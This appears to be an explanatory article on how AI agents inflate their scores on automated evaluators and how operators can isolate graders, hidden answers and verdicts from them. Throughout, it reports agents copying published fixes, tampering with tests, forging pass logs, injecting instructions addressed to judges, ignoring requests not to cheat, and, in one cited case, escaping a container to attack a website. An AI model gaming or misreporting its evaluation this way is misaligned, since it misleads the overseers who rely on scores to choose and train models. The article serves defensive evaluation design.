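# Keeping an Automated Evaluator Separate from the AI Agent It Scores

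## How an agent can influence its own score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a file system. In testing, the agent includes these tools and everything the system produces. Developers test agents on more tasks than people could grade by hand, so they rely on an automated evaluator, which is everything used to score an agent's work without a person. They use the scores to compare models, choose which version to release and, during training, decide which behaviour to reinforce. But an agent's tools can also let it interact with the evaluator, and its score can then rise without its work improving. Researchers call this reward hacking.

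### What an automated evaluator consists of

Automated evaluators usually grade in one of three ways, and many combine them. Tests run the agent's work, such as a program it was asked to repair, and check how that work behaves. Scoring code compares an answer with an expected one, for instance by looking for an exact match. A judge is a language model that grades the output, usually using a written rubric. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, tests and scoring code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A judge handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary from run to run and it needs calibration against human graders.

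All of these depend on material that the agent should not control. This material includes hidden data, such as the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs, which the agent must not obtain.

A hypothetical research agent writes 2,000 sourced briefs a month. The briefs can't be checked by running them or by comparing them to an answer key, so an automated judge reads each one and marks it acceptable or not. People audit 200 of them, leaving 1,800 that only the judge assesses. Real research agents' work is similarly hard to check. Anthropic notes that experts can disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the right answer changes as the sources change.

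### Three kinds of access

**Reading the answers or the grading code.** Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that maintainers fixed long ago. An agent with web access can find the published fix and copy it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for leaks that occur during the evaluation. Unlike the older problem of test questions ending up in a model's training data, these leaks can affect a benchmark newer than the model. If the research agent could open a folder containing the judge's rubric, it could write every brief to match the rubric's wording, regardless of the quality of the research.

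**Editing what the grader relies on.** An agent can change the tests, the scoring program or a record that the grader consults. In *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that altered the component that collects its changes, to hide edits outside the permitted files. The agent gained nothing because the grader ran separately on its own clean copy. If the research agent itself saved the web pages that the judge used to check quotations, it could similarly alter a page to make a false quotation pass.

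**An agent that sees its score can adapt to it** without any breach. It submits work, learns how it scored, revises and submits again. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) records a typical case in which agents assigned to train other models ran the test, read which items had failed, wrote training examples to cover those items, and ran the test again. If the operator of the research agent returned the judge's verdict on every brief, the agent could rewrite each rejected brief until it passed. Some of the rewrites would be better briefs, but others would only be phrased in a way that the judge happens to accept.

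Such a score is wrong regardless of what the agent intended. NIST defines cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something improper. That seems the right test for measurement, since a copied answer misleads readers of the score equally in either case. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, the AI company Poolside saw an agent look up a published program that solved a problem similar to part of its task, which a competent engineer would also do.

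### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Harder optimisation makes the problem worse because selecting for higher scores also selects for larger errors. Suppose the judge's score for a brief is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances *v*ᵩ and *v*ₑ. If a brief scores *m* points above average, error accounts for an expected *m* × *v*ₑ / (*v*ᵩ + *v*ₑ) of those points, which is half of them when the variances are equal. In that case, moving from a brief that scores two points above average to one that scores four raises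 the expected extra quality from one point to two, but it also doubles the expected gap between score and quality.

Optimising for a judge's score can do more harm when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal curve. A judge that gave full marks to any brief containing a certain phrase would make such errors. The highest scores then consist almost entirely of error, and a more thorough search mostly finds more of it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on this tail. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. The proof assumes that goal and error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops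 that assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error both have light tails. For heavy-tailed errors, it constructs an example in which over-optimisation still occurs.

*Embedded Agency* calls selection on error regressional Goodhart and lists three other mechanisms. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, optimisation changes a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the system under test actively manipulates the measure.

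Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect by optimising against one learned scoring model while tracking quality with a separate one. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the pattern to watch for, independently measured quality can rise, peak and then fall while the optimised score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture the adversarial variant, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, but they warned that this might change.

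*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that combines several of these mechanisms. An agent had to write a compiler. At one point it had a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the tests the agent could see and 43% of a hidden set. Another version only stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

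### How much scores change

In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, reported the adversarial variant. Models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer used to check their work. NIST quotes this observation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures from one experiment in which asking models not to cheat did not reduce the rate of hacking. Models hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

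In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three question-answering benchmarks and logged every page the agents retrieved. On about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, including the answers, from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. In some logs, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. NIST gives this widely repeated figure as a fall in performance without mentioning that it applies only to that 3% of questions. Over a whole benchmark, 15% of 3% is roughly half a point, and Han and colleagues describe the overall drop as modest. They also point out that one point can reorder the top models on a hard benchmark. Their detector caught only copies on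 one site whose addresses contained the benchmark's name, so the true extent of leakage was probably larger.

The effect is much bigger on coding benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports 2026 measurements from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor was given the problem and the full record of each run, but not the result. It classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved. Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter environment that removed the project's history and limited internet access to a short list of package sources.

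| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, Composer lost 7.5, and the GPT models lost between 1.1 and 3.8.

The audit counted how often the model retrieved a fix, while the rerun measured how much retrieval raised its score. If 63% of successes came from retrieval, then retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the 87 points, yet closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of those bugs unaided and looked up the answer anyway. So the share of runs that cheat is a poor guide to how far the score is inflated. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because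 it promotes its own private benchmark, but the largest gap Jain reports on SWE-bench Pro is for Cursor's own model, which makes the figures easier to trust. The exact figures depend on the prompt, because attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

Poolside found the same weakness while training its Laguna M.1 model. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by "20%" over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model at the top of the public leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump. The test environments still contained each project's later history, including the reference solution. After removing that history, the team reviewed individual runs and found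 agents searching for the same solutions on the public site that hosts the code, and then in web archives and package registries. Instructing the agents not to copy reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Adams and colleagues give no rates and ran no controlled comparison of scores, so their account is better evidence of how such a leak is discovered than of how much it raises scores.

Cheating can leave an evaluator without a usable score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than it had seen for any other public model on its standard agent set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours,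 with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Rates of cheating vary widely with the task. Rogero cites a METR finding from early 2026 that Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of runs on one set of tasks, but the same model lost less than a point in Cursor's test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), models reached answers without doing the work in between one in eight and one in two runs. At the low end, Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%.

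Even so, agents in that last study scored 18 points higher on the cases they could test against than on hidden ones. Part of this gap exists because some hidden cases posed different problems by design; where both sets were alike, the gap was about 11 points. *AgentSWE* (2026) shows a similar gap. Over 25 runs, agents gained an average of 13.1 points on their development set (the test items whose scores they could see while improving their work) but only 1.8 points on items they could not see. An operator who watches only for deliberate cheating will miss most of this inflation in scores.

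It may also explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models game their scores more. Jain found larger gaps in newer Claude models, while Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker ones. But Cursor measured the retrieval of known answers, which takes skill at searching. In *SpecBench*, deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose parts passed their separate tests but failed to work together. Better engineering shrinks that kind of gap but doesn't discourage an agent from looking for the answer.

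Agents also keep looking for the answer when it is out of reach. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed the known leaks in a coding environment and found that nearly every model tested still tried to recover the solution, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak. The search can also extend beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face itself, and Rogero writes that they apparently did so to cheat on the tests they had been set.

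## Placing the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach

An evaluator usually has to run a program to grade it. The program can then act on anything around it, including the tests and the record of their results. An operator can limit this by choosing where to run the agent's work, where to keep the expected answers and which part of the system issues the verdict.

### Why a shared environment makes scores unreliable

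Many coding benchmarks run their tests in the same container (an isolated software environment) that the agent worked in. By then the agent may have replaced a tool that the tests call. Even if it left the container's tools alone, the code it wrote runs alongside the tests, often in the same process, and can rewrite their report to show that every test passed. The grader cannot distinguish that report from one produced by a real success. Better tests do not solve the problem, because the agent's code can alter the report even when the tests are correct.

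Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how common this weakness is in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They told three frontier models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them, and withheld the grading code. The models found a way to cheat on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found a way on 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were told to cheat, these figures show how many tasks allow cheating, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

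*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with an automated tool, BenchJack. The tool found 219 distinct flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. A coding agent then patched the benchmarks, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had good isolation. It found new exploits on the others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need to be redesigned.

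### Attack classes and security goals

A redesign has to cover every route from the agent's work to its score. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documented attacks into six classes and assigns each to one of four security goals. The table adds a description of how each attack might look for the research agent.

| Attack class | What happens | Example for the research agent | Security goal |
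|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers, hidden tests or acceptance conditions | It reads the judge's list of facts to check | Mutual isolation |
| Forged observations | The grader accepts a report of success without checking it | It attaches a log stating that every quotation matched its source | Verdict integrity |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or files they depend on | It edits the saved web pages that the judge consults | Mutual isolation |
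| Cross-case interference | Something left over from one test changes the result of another | One brief leaves text that the judge still has in its context when it reads the next | Test case isolation |
| Malicious evidence | The agent's output exploits the component that reads it | A brief contains instructions addressed to the judge | Verdict integrity |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent reaches a destination it does not need, or misuses a permitted service | It passes notes between runs through its permitted file store | Access control |

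Mutual isolation means the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and the agent's work passes between them through one defined channel. Verdict integrity means only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run. Test case isolation keeps each test from affecting the others. Access control limits the agent to the resources a written policy allows.

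### What a separate grading environment achieves

The simplest step towards these goals is to run the tests in a container that the agent has never used. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this would prevent. Three annotators reviewed each of 456 recorded runs selected from three public benchmarks, and identified 419 episodes in which an agent tried to exploit the grading. For each of six standard protections, the researchers then worked out which of the routes used in those episodes it would have closed on its own.

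A separate grading environment worked by far the best, closing the routes in 82–95% of the affected tasks for each of four problems: agents seeing protected material, controlling parts of the grader, slipping undeclared files into grading, and supplying the score themselves. Some measures that take less work also helped. Hiding the grader's files until grading began prevented most of the leaks, and running the agent under an account without special privileges prevented about half. These estimates come from recorded runs and may be too high, because an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

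None of the six protections had any effect on fail-open handling, where a grader counts a crash or a timeout as a pass, or on tests that the agent can satisfy without doing the task as intended. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 that received full marks from an isolated grader. In a theorem-proving task, the agent's submission switched off a check that the grader depended on. In a task about matching customer records, the agent found the correct answers online and submitted them in the required format.

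A stronger sandbox would not have prevented either. A sandbox enforces the boundaries the operator sets, and most attacks on grading stay within them. If the tests run beside the agent's code, putting both in a virtual machine does not separate them. In the *BenchShield* analysis, restricting the system calls and privileges available inside the container closed only 2% of routes. Besides deciding what belongs inside the sandbox, the operator must also prevent escapes from it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did break out of a container.

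Zeng and colleagues tested separation on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They moved grading into a separate container, then ran up to 15 rounds of automated repair in which the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked for ways to cheat and fixed the weaknesses it found. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, passed without solving the task.

| State of the benchmark | Attacker cannot see the grading code | Attacker has a list of known exploits | Attacker can read the grading code |
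|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate container and repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation more than halved the success rate of an attacker who could not see the grading code, and known exploits mostly stopped working. It made almost no difference against an attacker who could read the grading code. The agent's files still had to go into the new container, where the tests ran the agent's code, so an attacker who knew what the tests looked for could still interfere with them.

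The choice of which files to copy mattered a great deal. In one task, the separated grader at first received the agent's whole working directory, so tests written by the agent could replace the real ones. Attackers who could read the grading code succeeded 86.6% of the time when the repair process could not change the list of files to copy, compared with 63.1% when it could. Repairs without any separation left that rate at 92.8%, which supports the view that patching cannot secure a shared environment.

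Hardening a grader can also make it reject good work. Each repair had to pass a review, accept solutions known to be valid, and leave the task solvable for a model starting from scratch. With these checks, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 93.1% on the original benchmark to 91.2%, compared with 71.2% without them.

### How SplitBench grades a task

SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, also moves the verdict out of the container that runs the agent's code. Its design assumes that the code has already taken over that container.

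One of its tasks comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. The agent must extend a small scripting language called ABS so that a slice can take a step, as in Python. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second character and must give `"ace"`. In the original benchmark, a single test file holds both the expression and the expected value, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench grades the task in five steps:

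1. **Capture the agent's files.** Once the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench copies out the files that the agent changed in the directories meant for its work. Here these are the source files of the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS scripts. Test files, compiled files and any system tools that the agent replaced stay behind.
2. **Replay them on a clean baseline.** SplitBench adds the captured files to a fresh copy of the task's original environment and builds the interpreter once.
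3. **Run each case in a fresh environment.** A case is one test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The ABS task has 109 inputs in four cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the built interpreter, with no network access, and receives expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]` without their expected values. SplitBench destroys the environment when the case ends.
4. **Return only the outputs.** A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and reports what comes out. It contains no expected values and makes no decision about correctness.
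5. **Compare the outputs with hidden data elsewhere.** A trusted program called the Oracle runs outside all of these environments and holds the hidden data. It checks that the reported value is `"ace"`.

The agent's code could take over the adapter and send back any output. Reporting that every test had passed would have no effect, because the Oracle compares values. To pass, the code would have to return `"ace"` for an expression it first received during grading, in an environment with no answers and no way to fetch them. If the inputs are well chosen, that amounts to implementing the feature.

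Fresh environments matter because a submission can tamper with its own later tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a file that works both as a Python program and as a C program. The original tests run both versions in one environment, where the Python version can overwrite the compiled C program before it runs. SplitBench runs each version in a separate environment.

The Oracle also needs protection from what it reads. It accepts only one piece of structured data, in a predefined format and below a size limit, and it runs under time and memory limits. Houlamy and colleagues added the memory limit after a reviewer found that a submission could report an enormous number and exhaust the machine's memory. If the adapter crashes or times out, the case fails. If SplitBench's own infrastructure breaks, the attempt gets no verdict and never counts as a pass. These rules prevent fail-open errors,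 which isolation alone does not prevent.

Some tasks can be graded without running anything. When the agent's result is a file, such as a list of chess moves, the Oracle reads the file and compares it with the hidden answer. The research agent's briefs are similar, except that there is no exact answer to compare them with.

### What has to stay secret

In SplitBench, only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent may know everything else, including the adapter and the Oracle's code, because a benchmark's published code can end up in a model's training data or on a site the agent may visit. The Oracle's code reveals how it compares values but not the values themselves. The operator picks a new seed for each run, and the seed determines any random test inputs. An agent that knew the seed could work out those inputs beforehand and store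 the right outputs.

Keeping the grading code secret is a weaker protection. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on even the fully repaired graders rose from 12.1% to 63.1% once the attacker could read their code. An operator who relies on secrecy has to prevent every leak for as long as the benchmark is in use, and cannot let outsiders inspect the grader.

A secret seed would also help with the research agent. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, two of them false, and the judge checks five. If the agent knows which five, it can make sure those are sound. If the evaluator picks them at random after the brief arrives, it finds at least one false citation about 45% of the time, and the agent can't exploit the rule even if it knows it. Over 2,000 briefs a month, a habit of false citation would show up quickly.

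The judge's rubric is riskier to publish than the Oracle's rules. The Oracle only checks whether a value matches, but the judge interprets its rubric, so an agent that knows the exact wording can tailor its brief to score higher. To make this harder, the operator can tell the agent what standards a brief must meet but withhold the judge's full prompt and any reference facts.

### How well SplitBench works

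Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. One AI coding agent wrote each conversion and another checked it for faults, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The reviewer found something to fix in 173 of the 180, including at least one security problem in 67, so a first attempt is rarely ready to use.

The new graders agreed with the benchmarks' own (native) graders in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In each comparison, both graders scored the same files from an attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT 6.1 Sol. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because the agent had changed the test files or added broken ones, which SplitBench ignores and the native grader runs. In another five, the tests had crashed and the native grader counted them as passed. The last involved a program whose result depended on timing. These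 figures exclude seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement rate to 98.2%.

The team then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In the limited-knowledge setting, the model had the task and a description of SplitBench's design. In the full-knowledge setting, it also had the adapter and the Oracle's code, but never the hidden data. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows.

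| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

When the team regraded the 47 passes that exploited weak tests, the native graders also accepted 40, so most of the passes were possible before SplitBench existed. In the three faked implementations, the agent's code ran inside the adapter and produced the expected outputs by other means, such as handing the work to an existing library. One of the two conversion errors left the expected answer in a comment in the Oracle's code, where the attacker read it. Public grading code is safe only if someone has checked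 that it contains no hidden data.

Finding no flaw in SplitBench is encouraging, but the test was limited. The attacker had one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and its instructions forbade escaping the container or attacking the network controls. The same model had also written the conversions, so as the attacker it may have missed flaws that it had missed when writing them. The 25% of attempts that passed with full knowledge can't be compared directly with the 63.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured, because the attackers and tasks differed.

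During conversion, the agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. SplitBench accepted none of them because the team admitted a conversion only if it rejected every attack written against it. The native graders accepted 230, which is more informative because it shows how easily agents can tamper with the graders in current use.

### What the design cannot fix

The tests for at least 34 of the 180 converted tasks accept work that does not solve the task. One task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so it accepted a file containing every number below ten million. Some benchmarks need better tests more than they need a better grader. Terminal-Bench supplied 68 of the converted tasks, and 29 of them have weak tests, compared with only five of the 112 from DeepSWE.

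Because both benchmarks are public, an agent may recall or look up a solution, and only unpublished test inputs can prevent this. The network policy controls which sites an agent can reach but not what it does there.

SplitBench copies files, so it cannot grade a task that requires the agent to leave a service running, such as a web server. Three Terminal-Bench tasks failed to convert for this reason. Harbor, the framework whose task format both benchmarks use, has the same limit when it grades in a separate container.

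When a task has a speed target, the Oracle cannot rely on a running time reported from the agent's environment, because the agent's code controls that environment. Four tasks failed to convert for this reason. Zeng and colleagues separated the grading of KernelBench, a benchmark of fast GPU programs, by measuring time outside the program's process. When Opus 5 acted as an attacker and could not see the grading code, separation reduced its success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%. When it could see the code, its success rate was still 92.5% after separation and 81.1% after repairs.

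SplitBench also makes one exception to its rule in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, where the Oracle accepts the reported results of regression tests. These tests check that existing features still work, and DeepSWE has so many that converting them all would have taken a lot of work. An agent could forge the results to hide that it had broken an existing feature, but it would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

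### How existing frameworks compare

Few operators will build a grader from scratch, so the table shows where some common frameworks run the agent's code during grading and where the verdict comes from. It mostly follows the account by Houlamy and colleagues, whose own design competes with these frameworks.

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs for grading | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
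| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Usually the sandbox the agent worked in | Scoring code on the host, using results from that sandbox |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's changes applied | A test log that the agent's code can write to |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in the same container, under a different user account |
| Harbor, shared container | The agent's container | A test script in the same container |
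| Harbor, separate verifier | A second container that receives copied files | A test script in the second container |
| SplitBench | A fresh container for each case | The Oracle, outside every container |

Inspect's scoring code is out of the agent's reach, but it usually takes its measurements in an environment the agent has modified. The SWE-bench harness instead starts from a clean container, but then reads a log that the agent's code can forge. A comment in the harness's code describes this weakness, and the harness catches forged lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

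In Harbor, the test script writes the score to a file inside the environment where it runs. The operator can move this step to a separate container by changing a setting, which takes the least work of any improvement in the table. In October 2026, Harbor's developers also proposed the Rewardkit Worker, a tool that runs submitted code under an unprivileged account. The expected answers stay in the same container, protected by file permissions, and each task's author decides whether to use the tool.

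A separate container is probably enough for a private benchmark whose grading code the agent has never seen. If the grader is public, or the agent has a strong incentive to defeat it, the verdict should come from a system the agent can't reach.

### A procedure for the research agent

Wang and colleagues turned the flaws they found into a checklist of 30 items for people who design benchmarks. Most of it applies to any automated evaluator, and it reduces to seven steps. For the research agent, they would work as follows:

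1. **List everything the judge reads, and ask what would happen if the agent controlled it.** The list includes the brief, the cited pages, file names and any notes from earlier runs.
2. **Give the judge its own account, storage and credentials.** The agent's account can write finished briefs to one folder and has no access to the judge's prompt, reference facts or verdicts. The judge's account reads from that folder and stores its results elsewhere. The two should also use separate accounts with the model provider, because a shared account may include file storage that both can reach. SplitBench goes further and keeps provider keys away from the agent altogether, by adding them to its requests as they pass through a relay.
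3. **Copy the work out and collect the evidence again.** The evaluator takes a copy of the brief that the agent can no longer edit. It then downloads each cited page itself instead of using copies that the agent saved.
4. **Treat the brief as data.** The evaluator accepts plain text up to a fixed length and never opens a format that can run code. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders that loaded the agent's output in such a format and so let it run code during grading. The judge's prompt should mark clearly where the brief begins and ends, and the evaluator should remove any text addressed to the judge. The judge replies in fixed fields and assesses specific claims. Simple code can check some things without it, such as whether a quotation appears on the cited page.
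5. **Never let an error count as a pass.** If the judge times out or returns an unreadable verdict, the brief goes back in the queue or to a person. It also stays in the total, because an agent could otherwise raise its pass rate by writing briefs that crash the judge.
6. **Remove permissions that the agent does not need.** A research agent needs broad access to the web, so the operator cannot restrict it to a short list of sites. It has no need to run as an administrator, however, or to reach the company's internal network.
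7. **Attack the evaluator before relying on it.** The operator submits an empty brief, one with invented quotations and one that praises its own accuracy. If the judge accepts any of them, it is not ready. Someone should then try to get a brief accepted without doing the research, and repeat the attempt whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

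## Deciding what the agent may learn about its score

Even when an agent can't access the grader, someone usually tells it or its developers how it scored, because improving an agent requires feedback. But feedback also reveals details of the particular test items and judge, and the agent can fit its work to those instead of getting better. The operator therefore has to decide what feedback to release and when.

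### What each kind of feedback gives away

| What the operator discloses | What it helps the agent improve | What it lets the agent fit |
|---|---|---|
| Test items, such as the topics of the briefs | Coverage of the subjects that users ask about | Those topics, for which it can prepare material in advance |
| The rubric | Standards it did not know about, such as a source for every figure | The judge's wording and blind spots |
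| A verdict on each item | Specific faults, especially if the judge gives reasons | Both the items and the judge, because it sees which change turned a fail into a pass |
| One total | The choice between two versions | Chance differences, if it can ask often enough |

Verdicts on individual items reveal far more than a total score. Verdicts on 200 briefs give the agent 200 yes-or-no answers. The total can take only 201 values, so it carries less information than eight yes-or-no answers.

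The effect of a score also depends on when it is used. During a run, the agent can use a verdict to rewrite the same brief until it passes, but may learn nothing that helps with the next one. Between versions, developers use scores to change the agent's instructions and tools, so both the improvements and the fitting to the judge carry over to new topics. In training, each verdict changes the model itself. This can build in whatever behavior satisfies the judge, which is much harder to undo than a change to a prompt.

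### Why a hidden test wears out

Suppose the research agent's developers build 50 variants, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and score them all on the same 200 hidden topics. Chance moves each score by a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 68%. On a fresh set of 200 topics, the same variant would score about 60%, give or take 3.5 points. This inflation occurs even though nobody cheated or saw any of the items. Real variants share most of their design and tend to fail on the same topics, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the expected inflation falls from 7.8 points to 5.5.

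A standard bound limits this kind of error when the developers choose all their variants before seeing any scores. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the probability that any of *k* scores misses its true value by more than *ε* on a test of *n* items is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For 50 variants and 200 items, every score is within 13.8 points of its true value with at least 95% probability. The margin is 9.6 points for a single variant and 16.3 points for a thousand, so it grows slowly as variants are added.

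The bound no longer holds when developers use earlier scores to design the next variant. Those scores contain information about the hidden items, so the new variant is no longer independent of the test. Blum and Hardt show that a contestant who knows nothing about the right answers can submit *k* random guesses and combine them according to their scores. The combined entry appears to beat chance by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), although its true accuracy is still 50%. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The combined entry did much better than chance on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

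The damage depends on how much information the scores release. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if all the answers so far fit into *b* bits, a given strategy can lead to at most 2^*b* different next steps. The ordinary bound still works if it counts every variant the developers might have built, not just those they built. For the 50 variants and 200 items, this gives the following margins.

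| How the developers choose the 50 variants | Guaranteed margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All before any scoring | 13.8 points |
| One at a time, knowing only whether each earlier one passed a fixed mark | 31 points |
| One at a time, knowing each earlier one's exact score | 81 points |

These are worst cases, and human developers often do much less harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, and found little overfitting to the public scores. They suggest that people learn little about the test if they only check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best. An agent that submits thousands of times and optimises directly for the score is closer to the worst case.

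### The reusable holdout

Two algorithms from 2015 let people query a hidden test many times while limiting what they learn from it. The first, by Dwork and colleagues, is called Thresholdout, and it uses two sets of items. The analyst can see one freely, as with a development set, and can query the other (the holdout) only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as a variant's pass rate. The algorithm works out the answer on both sets.
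2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the answer from the visible set. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

An analyst therefore uses up the holdout mainly by overfitting to the visible set. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

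One test of Thresholdout used random data, where no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The analyst had training and holdout sets of 10,000 examples each, and selected 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both. Measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was then over 63%. Thresholdout avoided this false result, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points.

The formal guarantee is less practical, because the theorem requires about five million holdout items for 50 questions, a margin of five points and a budget of one overfitted answer. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout.

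### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, which only need to show the best result so far:

1. The algorithm scores each new submission on the hidden set.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

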